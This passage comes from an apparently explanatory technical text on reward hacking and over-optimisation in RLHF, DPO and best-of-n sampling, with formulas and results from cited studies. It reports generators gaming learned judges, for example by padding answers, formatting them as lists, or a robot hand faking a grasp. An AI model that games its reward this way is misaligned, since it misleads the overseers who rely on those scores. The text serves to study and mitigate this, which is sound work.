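The developer still needs to know roughly where the peak is. The judge's score doesn't show this, because it keeps rising past the peak. Fitting α and β doesn't help either, since that requires gold scores. The developer needs a more trustworthy measure of quality than the judge, but if one were easy to obtain, it would make sense to train against it instead.

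People can provide such a measure, but it takes many comparisons. Suppose labellers compare the generator's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, and its win rate falls from 60% to 57% between two checkpoints (saved copies of the generator). Each checkpoint needs about 2,200 comparisons for this fall to be twice its standard error. Ten checkpoints would need 22,000, a third of the number that OpenAI collected for its whole 2020 summarising project. Detecting a fall half as large would take four times as many.

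Instead of stopping for good, a developer can pause, collect fresh comparisons on the current generator's answers, refit the judge and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new judge, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The additional gain is βd ln k. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and d = 10, a single judge gives 0.70 and four judges in succession give 2.08. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption in repeated training. Each judge also requires a new set of comparisons.

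Stopping a run at the perfect time yields only the best point in that run, and a different training method may reach a better one. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed how much each answer contributes to an update. Their method calculates how much the judge's final layer would have to change to move an answer's score from above its group's average to below it, or the reverse. If a small change is enough, the answer gets a low or even negative weight.

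On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter generator, this method's final gold score was higher than the peak of an ordinary run, which came at about 100 nats. By the end of training, the gold judge scored the new method's summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time, against 21% for the ordinary run. The method added almost no time per step. It still needed a KL penalty, and quality collapsed when the penalty strength was as low as 0.001. Ono and colleagues also used the gold judge to choose the settings for every method they compared, which a developer without a gold judge could not do.

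### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the penalised optimum derived in the previous section, p\*(x) = q(x) · e^(s(x)/β) / Z, where β is again the penalty strength. Solving for the score gives

s(x) = β ln(p\*(x)/q(x)) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

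P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[ln(p(A)/q(A)) − ln(p(B)/q(B))]))

Training adjusts the generator's probabilities until this formula predicts people's choices as well as possible. The generator writes no answers during training, and there is no separate judge whose errors it could learn to exploit.

Quality still rises and falls in much the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries. They used generators of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven penalty strengths. OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the generators' summaries with human-written ones.

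As the penalty weakened and the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Under weak penalties, most runs performed best after only a quarter of the training data and got worse with more. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and showed little or none with the largest generator. The smallest generator started getting worse almost immediately. Larger generators may do better because, in a direct method, the generator also takes the place of the judge, and Gao and colleagues found that larger judges are harder to over-optimise.

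The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. These data therefore support the rise and fall but are not enough to choose between the two formulas.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the comparisons don't fully determine the generator's probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B the same probability, and one person prefers A while another prefers B. The generator meets the training objective whenever it also makes A and B equally probable. It can give them 50% each, or give them 5% each and put the other 90% on an answer C that nobody has compared with anything.

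Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so training leaves many such choices open. In a small artificial problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

This was hard to predict from the usual training statistics. Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the generator's accuracy in predicting people's choices was clearly related to the win rate. As with reinforcement learning, choosing where to stop would have required an outside judge.

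*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that first learn from stored comparisons and then continue with reinforcement learning. It reports a failure mode in which staying closer to the reference model in the first stage makes reward hacking worse in the second. Researchers had assumed that staying closer would make the second stage safer.

### Several judges and a cautious score

Another response to over-optimisation is to train several judges and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. Five small judges learned from the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong to imitate disagreement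 between people.

The paper compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean (uncertainty-weighted scoring).

Suppose four judges score an answer at about 2 and the fifth gives it −1. The mean is 1.4, the lowest score is −1, and the uncertainty-weighted score is about 0.7 if the multiple is 0.5. Another answer gets 1.2 from all five judges, so it scores 1.2 under all three rules. The disputed answer therefore ranks higher under the mean but lower under the two cautious rules.

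With best-of-n, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the final gold score was up to about 75% higher than the average for a single judge, although taking the mean of the judges' scores still led to over-optimisation.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced the decline. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of quality. With a single judge, the penalty had to be twenty times as strong, and the generator improved much less as a result.

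Four or five judges gave most of the benefit. Training them took fairly little compute because they all started from the same pretrained model. But each judge has to score every output, so scoring compute grows in proportion to the number of judges.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the lowest-score rule to direct methods. The method trains several models on the comparisons, derives a score from each model's probabilities, and uses the lowest score.

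### Why shared errors survive

Results with human comparisons were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fitted 25 judges for each task and model size by pretraining five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 judges were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when picking the best of 16 outputs, two judges from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

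This suggests that a group of judges should work better if each comes from a separate pretraining run. In one best-of-n test on summaries, a larger judge preferred the chosen output to one from the starting model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose, 87.3% when five reward models sharing a pretrained model chose, and 90% when the five came from separate pretraining runs. The extra improvement requires pretraining five models, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning five copies of one.

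Reinforcement learning still exploited flaws that all five judges shared. Judges trained on conversations with an assistant rewarded answers written as lists. About 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, and people had chosen them no more often than they had rejected them. After training, about half of the generator's answers were lists. Summarisers copied more of the source text, while models rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and so made fewer specific claims that could contradict the source.

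The cautious rules can't prevent this, because they lower the score only when judges disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning on outputs that resemble the judges' data. On outputs unlike that data, the judges may all make the same mistake, and if they all score a bad output highly, training moves the generator towards it.

A formula analysed by Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, gives the size of the remaining problem. Suppose that each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error in their mean score then has variance

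σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

The first term shrinks as J grows, but the second approaches ρ. In one of their experiments, four judges reduced the error variance only as much as 1.5 independent judges would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, four judges leave 67% of a single judge's error variance and ten leave 60%, and adding more could not bring it below 56%. Scoring with ten judges would cost two and a half times as much as with four.

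Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect a shared error. If five judges all give an answer a score of 2, its quality may be 2, or it may be 0 with every judge overrating it by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence can tell them apart.

### Recent tests of judge groups

Experiments published in 2026 found smaller or less consistent benefits. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 solutions to each of 120 school-level maths problems, where checking the final answer measures quality exactly. For about 37% of the problems, at least one of the 32 solutions was correct. Picking solutions by the mean score of five judges gave a correct one for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than the average for single judges. The lowest-score and uncertainty-weighted rules both reached 10.8%, which is too close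 to 10% to distinguish them from the mean.

Ono and colleagues tested uncertainty-weighted scoring in reinforcement learning. They used three judges, each smaller than the single judge in the comparison, to keep total capacity about the same. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the gold judge preferred the generator's answer to a human-written reference.

| Task and generator | Before training | One judge | Three smaller judges |
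|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

On summaries, three judges did worse than one every time. On general instructions, training against one judge left the generator worse than it started. Training against three mostly prevented this but produced no real gain. Four of the six results for the three judges come from a single run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

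The judges' smaller size probably explains part of the loss, because size strongly affected the 2022 curves. It can't explain all of it, because the group still fell short with larger judges in the Pythia 1B experiment. A developer with a fixed budget may do better with one larger judge than with several small ones.

### What a gold judge leaves out

A gold judge makes these experiments affordable by assuming away some of the difficulty of judging on people's behalf. The curves of Gao and colleagues measure how a small judge's errors mislead a generator when the gold judge is right by definition, so they leave out people's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold judge trained on the same feedback might have scored the trick highly, and the experiment would then have recorded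 it as an improvement.

The gold judge may also share errors with the judges it is supposed to check. Eisenstein and colleagues first measured quality with a larger model fitted to the same human comparisons as their small judges. When they measured it again with PaLM 2, a Google language model that hadn't seen those comparisons, they found more cases of quality falling during reinforcement learning. A gold judge fitted to the same data as the small judges may therefore understate over-optimisation.

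Errors that only the gold judge makes can have the opposite effect. If it underrates an answer that the small judges score correctly, they all appear to have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors of this kind look exactly like an error shared by the whole group. They estimated that four judges were worth 1.5 independent ones, but they used another learned judge to measure quality, so the estimate may be too pessimistic.

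A gold judge also has to score outputs far from its training data, where it may itself be unreliable. People's ratings also fell in the 2020 experiment, but that doesn't show that people would place the peak where a gold judge does. Afrin and Shihab compared two possible gold judges from different model families and found that the correlation between the judges' rankings was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, a developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether training was still helping, depending on which model supplied the scores.

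## Choosing the best of many samples: computing expense as a limit

A developer who can't tell where true quality peaks may still stop before the peak because going further takes too much computing. This is most likely with best-of-n, because it requires generating and scoring n new answers for every request.

### How far n samples can move the output

To derive the formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n, we first rank all possible outputs by the judge's score. Each output gets a percentile u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher. If no single output is common and no two have the same score, the percentiles of the reference model's samples are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

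The best of n samples lies below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Its density is therefore n · u^(n−1), against a density of 1 for a single sample. The ratio p/q in the definition of KL divergence is then n · u^(n−1), and its logarithm is ln(n) + (n − 1) · ln(u). Averaged over the winning samples, ln(u) is −1/n, so

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

Researchers have often treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. It can overstate the divergence because outputs are discrete, so each one covers a range of percentiles. The derivation counts a move within that range as a change, even though the text is the same.

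In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln(2), or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 4.5 nats at n = 256 and keeps rising with n. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, which is usually the case for long answers but not for one-word answers.

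Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n samples gets a higher score from the judge than a single fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh sample is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score of all n + 1. The table combines the two limits with an illustrative price of 0.1 cents per sample.

| Samples, n | KL divergence in nats, at most | Judge prefers the result to a single sample, at most | Expense per request |
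|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.4 cents |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% | 1.6 cents |
| 256 | 4.5 | 99.6% | 26 cents |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | $60 |

Once n is large, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Going from 4.5 to 10 nats multiplies the samples by 234, and either the operator or the user pays for them on every request. By then, the judge's win rate can hardly rise any further.

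Best-of-n also keeps any output from becoming more than n times as probable as it was under the reference model, because the ratio n · u^(n−1) is never more than n. The reference model writes the odd phrase from the earlier example once in a million answers, and the judge scores it one point above everything else. With 256 samples, the phrase appears in about one answer in 3,900. With 60,000, it appears in about 6% of answers, compared with 99.8% under the penalised optimum at β = 0.05.

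### Paying for the search once

Reinforcement learning removes this limit because the developer does the search during training. A run that samples a million summaries generates as much text as answering 3,900 requests with best-of-256. After training, each request takes one sample, however far the generator has moved. The financial case for training therefore grows with the number of requests a developer expects.

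The over-optimised 2020 summariser had moved 250 nats from its reference model. According to the formula, best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to move that far. The two methods' divergences aren't directly comparable, but even moving 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per request.

Developers can also train a generator to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2. Repeating this can compound the drift quickly. If a generator learned to imitate its best-of-256 outputs perfectly, the best of 256 new samples would have the same distribution as the best of 65,536 original ones, which the same derivation puts at about 10 nats from the original generator. Two rounds of sampling and imitation would take 512 samples per training prompt, after which each user request would need only one sample. Real imitation is imperfect, so the actual drift would differ.

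### What a small average error allows

Sampling takes compute, which limits n whether or not more samples would help. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n experiments rose and then fell. Whether more samples help matters beyond best-of-n, since Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, liken reward optimisation in general to choosing among random draws using noisy comparisons.

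*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how much harm a large n can do. The analysis assumes that true quality has a fixed range, here 0 to 1, and that the judge's mean squared error on the reference model's outputs is at most ε². It also uses a coverage coefficient C, which is small when the reference model often produces good answers. If a tenth of the model's answers are correct and the goal is to produce only correct ones, C is 10.

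For large enough n, best-of-n falls short of that goal by no more than a constant times

C · ln(1/ε)/n + √(n · ε²)

The term with C shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The term with the square root grows, because selection can make an output up to n times as probable. The mean squared error among the winners is therefore at most n · ε², and their average error is at most the square root of that, √n · ε.

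A judge with a small average error can still do harm. Suppose the reference model writes a particular worthless answer once in 10,000 attempts. The judge overrates it by a full point, which puts it above everything else, and scores all other answers correctly. The mean squared error is 0.0001, so ε is 0.01. The judge chooses the worthless answer about 0.04% of the time with 4 samples, 2.5% with 256, and 63% with 10,000.

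Huang and colleagues proved that, for any average error ε up to a quarter of a point, there are cases in which the shortfall grows roughly as √(n · ε²), where n is the number of samples. A developer who knows only the judge's average error therefore can't rule out harm when n is large. Huang and colleagues constructed these cases for the proof, so we can't infer from them how often real judges fail this way.

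Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, gives each sample a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ. It sets λ so that the weights average 1, then picks a sample with probability roughly in proportion to its weight. Suppose a generator produces four kinds of answer equally often, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With enough samples, best-of-n nearly always picks an answer scoring 1.0. At β = 0.4, the pessimistic method picks the four kinds about 3%, 16%, 28% and 53% of the time, and these shares stay the same however many samples the operator draws. At β = 0.1, it picks only answers scoring 1.0.

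The weights increase linearly with the score, and for a given β they have a maximum that doesn't depend on n. This limits how much weight a rare overrated answer can gain. Once n is large enough, the guarantee on true quality no longer gets worse as n increases.

### Tests with 8,192 samples

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with checkable answers, using four reward models as judges. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Each cell gives the result for best-of-8,192 first, then the pessimistic method.

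| Judge | School maths (GSM8K) | Maths and chemistry questions (MMLU) | Advanced maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

Best-of-n did worse than a single sample only with the weakest judge, and the drop was clearly larger than its margin of error only on school maths. With the three stronger judges, best-of-n still beat a single sample at 8,192 samples, although accuracy may have been higher at some smaller n.

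The pessimistic method did better on average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers used its best β for each task but a single large n for best-of-n. They suspect its advantage is hard to see on right-or-wrong questions, because their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as possible on such tasks.

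*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that accuracy on school maths rose and then fell as n grew with standard best-of-n. It argues that an earlier remedy was too conservative because it rejected some better answers just for being slightly unusual. Its own cautious method kept improving as n grew.

### Soft best-of-n

Another way to restrain best-of-n is to choose among the samples at random, giving each a probability proportional to e^(λ · score). Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied this method, called soft best-of-n, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Suppose four samples score 0, 1, 2 and 3. At λ = 0, all four are equally likely to be chosen, so the user gets an ordinary sample from the reference model. At λ = 1, their chances are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. At λ = 3, the top sample is chosen 95% of the time.

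These weights have the same form as the penalised optimum, with λ in place of 1/β. With enough samples, soft best-of-n therefore approximates the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for, without training. It has the same weakness, because exponential weights strongly favour very high scores. Huang and colleagues note that in some cases no penalty strength lets this distribution match the guarantee of their linear weights.

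Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem about how true quality changes as the number of samples, n, grows. They assume that every output has a different score and replace the scores with percentiles. Under these conditions, quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to improve steadily.

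The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the judge's score, 0 from there to the 99.9th, 1 again up to the 99.9999th, and 0 everywhere else. Average quality is 0.40 for one sample, 0.56 for five, 0.10 for a hundred, 0.99 for ten thousand and almost 0 for ten million. The theorem does hold if quality has at most one peak or trough across the percentiles. That may be common, but a developer who sees average quality fall can't be sure it won't rise again with more samples.

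Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune for choosing n or λ. The developer collects some outputs with both the judge's scores and true-quality scores, which could come from a model too expensive for everyday use. For soft best-of-n, the procedure looks for the λ at which the judge's percentile no longer correlates with true quality among the selected answers. At that point, selecting more strongly for the judge's score brings no benefit.

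The developer has to do this only once, but needs true-quality scores for the answers the judge would pick when n is large. A random set of a thousand answers contains about ten from the judge's top 1% and one from its top 0.1%, so it gives little information about what happens when n is in the thousands.

They first tested the methods with an artificial flaw, reversing the judge's ranking within its top 5% of 60,000 answers to one summarising prompt. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with the ideal λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. A flaw in the top 5% should matter by then, because the best of 50 samples comes from that range 92% of the time.

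They then used reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons from a gold judge. In runs where quality rose and then fell as n grew, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak quality and stayed there. When the reward model disagreed with the gold judge from the start, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model. Choosing λ again depended on gold scores.

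### The expense of the judge

The judge has to score the sampled answers, which adds to the computation needed to generate them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) give figures for a case in which a reliable judge is expensive. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, to correct or retract false claims in its own answers. Checking a claim can require a web search, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and grade a large set of examples. They then trained probes, small networks that read a language model's internal activations, to predict Gemini's grades, and used the predictions in the reward.

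For the first 300 training steps, they estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064 as the judge, against $3,818 for the probes. The Gemini figure covers only search fees, assuming one search for each of the 32,768 graded outputs per step (9.8 million in all) at $35 per thousand searches. It leaves out the fees for running Gemini itself, the time spent waiting for it and the extra outputs that the training method grades and then discards. It also doesn't account for the possibility that training with a better judge would have taken fewer steps.

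The probe figure covers 128 GPUs for 12.43 hours at $2.40 per GPU-hour, but leaves out the cost of the grades used to train the probes. Gemini graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions for that training, which would add about $23,000 if each took one search. The probes would then be about 13 times cheaper for a single run, rather than 90 times. Later runs could reuse the probes, which would increase the saving.

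Other probes found the suspicious claims. To train those probes, Gemini checked about five million claims twice each, in batches of ten. At one search per batch, this would add roughly $35,000. A developer who used Gemini as the judge would also need a way to find the claims, so this expense doesn't clearly belong to either side of the comparison.

The probes worked well as a low-compute judge in this run. The generator wrote 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim, and the probes picked one. The full system reduced false claims by 58%, and ten percentage points of that reduction came from the generator making fewer false claims to begin with. It still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it hadn't simply become vaguer.

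During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the generator couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimisation might still defeat the probes. Gemini also measured the final results, so an error the probes had copied from Gemini could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand.

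Gemma, an even cheaper judge, did worse. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers had it grade its own corrections and trained against those grades. The resulting model made more false claims than before, which they attribute to Gemma's poor ability to tell good corrections from bad ones. They considered the experiment too expensive to repeat with the final method, so this is a single result from a different setup.

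A developer might accept a weaker judge because it costs much less. At 3.5 cents per search, $3,818 pays for about three training steps with Gemini, or 300 with existing probes. For best-of-256, the searches alone would cost about $9 per request. A cheaper judge makes much more optimisation affordable, but if it also has larger errors, the generator can exploit them for longer. In Huang and colleagues' bound for best-of-n, doubling the judge's typical error raises the √(n · ε²) part as much as quadrupling the number of samples.

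As a compromise, Prasad and colleagues suggest sending the expensive judge only the outputs on which the probe is uncertain. Sending it 5% of the outputs would reduce the search fees from $344,064 to about $17,000. But the expensive judge would never grade an output that the probe confidently overrated, and training would keep making such outputs more common.

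## Longer answers: a drift that is easy to measure and costs money on every reply

A trained generator writes one answer per request, so it avoids the expense of best-of-n. But training often makes that answer longer, and the extra tokens cost money on every reply. Length is also the best documented form of drift, partly because a program can count tokens exactly.

### From a mild preference to a strong incentive

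People choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured this in three datasets in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, where people judged answers to general questions. It won 59.6% in Stack, where votes on a technical forum decided the winner, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of artificial conversations. *RRM* (2024) reports about 60% for its own data. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more information.

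Training a reward model can exaggerate people's preference for longer answers. In the data used for *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), people preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 86.8% of those pairs, but on only 39.3% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer, so it favoured the longer answer in about 78% of all pairs.

Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason why reward models favour longer answers when they tracked how confidently one predicted each comparison during training. For most comparisons, it hardly favoured either answer. When it was confident, rightly or wrongly, it mostly favoured the longer one. Length is easy to learn, so it can dominate when the other reasons for people's choices are hard to predict.

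Optimisation exaggerates the preference again. Suppose a reward model has learned only that people prefer the longer answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the answers in each pair typically differed by 50 tokens, and the reward model extrapolates linearly, an answer with 600 extra tokens scores 4.9 points higher, which the formula translates into a prediction that people would prefer it 99% of the time.

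Even a fixed advantage of 0.41 can change the generator greatly. At a KL penalty strength of 0.05, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 3,300.

### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against a reward model for each dataset. They grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. This separates gains within a band, which owe little to length, from gains that may come entirely from answers moving into longer bands.

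They then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which depends only on an answer's length and is highest at the target length L. The table compares the results, with win rates measured against the starting model.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after training on the reward model | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
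|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share was still only 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already near the length limit, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

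Language models imitating human raters decided the win rates. They may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight samples from the starting model, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those from the model trained on the formula, yet they won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training on the formula had somehow made the answers better as well as longer.

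### Useful length and padding

The KL penalty may explain the higher win rate. Without it, training on the length formula produced RLCD answers of 163 tokens instead of 98, and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the generator had to add length through description. The extra 65 tokens without the penalty were probably padding.

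Average length alone doesn't show whether a model is reasoning more or exploiting a reward for length. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that correct solutions were much shorter on average than incorrect ones. Harder problems can lead to both longer solutions and more errors, so this doesn't prove that writing more causes mistakes. When models in the study were rewarded for longer solutions to encourage more complex reasoning, they exploited the reward.

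### What the extra tokens cost

In an experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the average answer from a small Qwen model grew from 218 to 847 tokens during training. The table below applies this growth to a million replies at the output prices on Anthropic's *Pricing* page in November 2026. Answers from Anthropic's models may not have grown this way, so the figures only show the scale of the expense.

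| Model | Price per million output tokens | At 218 tokens | At 847 tokens | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | $109 | $424 | $315 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $2,180 | $8,470 | $6,290 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $4,360 | $16,940 | $12,580 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $8,720 | $33,880 | $25,160 |

At the Opus price, the extra text costs 1.3 cents per reply. If the conversation continues, the model reads the reply again as input on the next turn, which adds a quarter of a cent at the ordinary input price and much less if the text is cached.

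This limit weakens as tokens get cheaper. The same growth would cost $47,175 on the older Claude Opus 4.1, at $75 per million output tokens. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the output price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna from $6 to $1.20 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). That cut would reduce the extra expense from $3,774 to $755.

### Who pays for longer answers

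Under a flat subscription, the developer pays for the extra computation that longer answers need but earns nothing more, so it has a good reason to stop the drift. Usage limits pass some of the cost on to subscribers. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's $20-a-month plan has such limits, and that longer conversations use up more of the allowance.

Under per-token pricing, the customer pays for the extra length. If the price exceeds the developer's computing cost, longer answers increase the developer's profit. The developer then has a financial reason to shorten them only if customers compare total bills and might switch to a competitor. Some customers evidently do compare, since OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as trained to complete tasks in fewer tokens and at a lower cost per task.

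An OpenAI help page describes how ChatGPT billing switches from rates based on the model and the number of messages to rates based on tokens. Under the old rates, a padded reply used no more of a customer's budget than a short one.

Neither system accounts for the reader's time. The extra 629 tokens are about 470 English words, or two minutes of reading. Reading a million such replies in full would take people about 33,000 extra hours, which are worth far more than $12,580. A developer who looks only at the computing bill will therefore tolerate much more padding than readers would.

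### Subtracting a penalty for length

The simplest countermeasure is to subtract α × length from the judge's score. In the earlier example, the reward model added about 0.008 points per token, so α = 0.008 would cancel the bias.

In a real reward model, the relation between length and score isn't necessarily linear, and Chen and colleagues point out that it can keep changing as the generator changes. Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a small additional model to the curve relating length to reward, then use it to correct the reward model.

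A length penalty also penalizes useful tokens as much as padding. When Singhal and colleagues added one, the reward did not rise during training on two of their three datasets. On RLCD, the penalty shortened the answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated raters preferred them to the ordinary run's answers only 44% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that a length penalty lowered the win rate against the starting model, from 66.6% to 60.4%.

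### A judge with a separate length score

*ODIN* removes length bias while the developer fits the reward model. The model's final layer produces a quality score and a length score, and fitting makes their sum predict people's choices. An additional term pushes the quality score's correlation with token count towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. Another term keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features. During reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the generator using only the quality score.

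This takes almost no extra computation, because the two scores share the rest of the network. In a test by Chen and colleagues, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The new reward model was still biased towards longer answers. It was right on 82.4% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and 45.4% of the others, so it scored the longer answer higher about 73% of the time. The correlation between length and score across answers to many prompts can be close to zero even if the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher.

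Chen and colleagues tested whether the method improved the generator by comparing generators whose answers had about the same average length. By GPT-4's ratings, the 7-billion-parameter generator did better with *ODIN* than with a length penalty, although they ran fewer experiments with the penalty. Eight college students also preferred the *ODIN* answers at each of three lengths, in a small study with 60 prompts per length.

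The method assumes that good answers are no longer than bad ones on average. If detailed answers are better, removing the correlation between length and score also removes some of what the judge has learned about quality. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reduces length bias with a different adjustment to the reward model, and also lets the developer choose how strong the correction is.

### Evaluation at equal length

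Length also affects the tests that developers use to compare finished models. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model won 22.9% of the time against its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible.

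They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(model + length + instruction))

The model term represents the general difference between the two models. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when that difference is large. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After all three terms are fitted, the length term is set to zero and the win rate is recalculated.

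Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length term is +0.6 and the instruction term is zero. They sum to +0.2, which gives an ordinary win rate of 55%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to 40%, so the model won most of its comparisons only because its answers were longer.

The correction narrowed the baseline's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had favoured length more than people did, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant.

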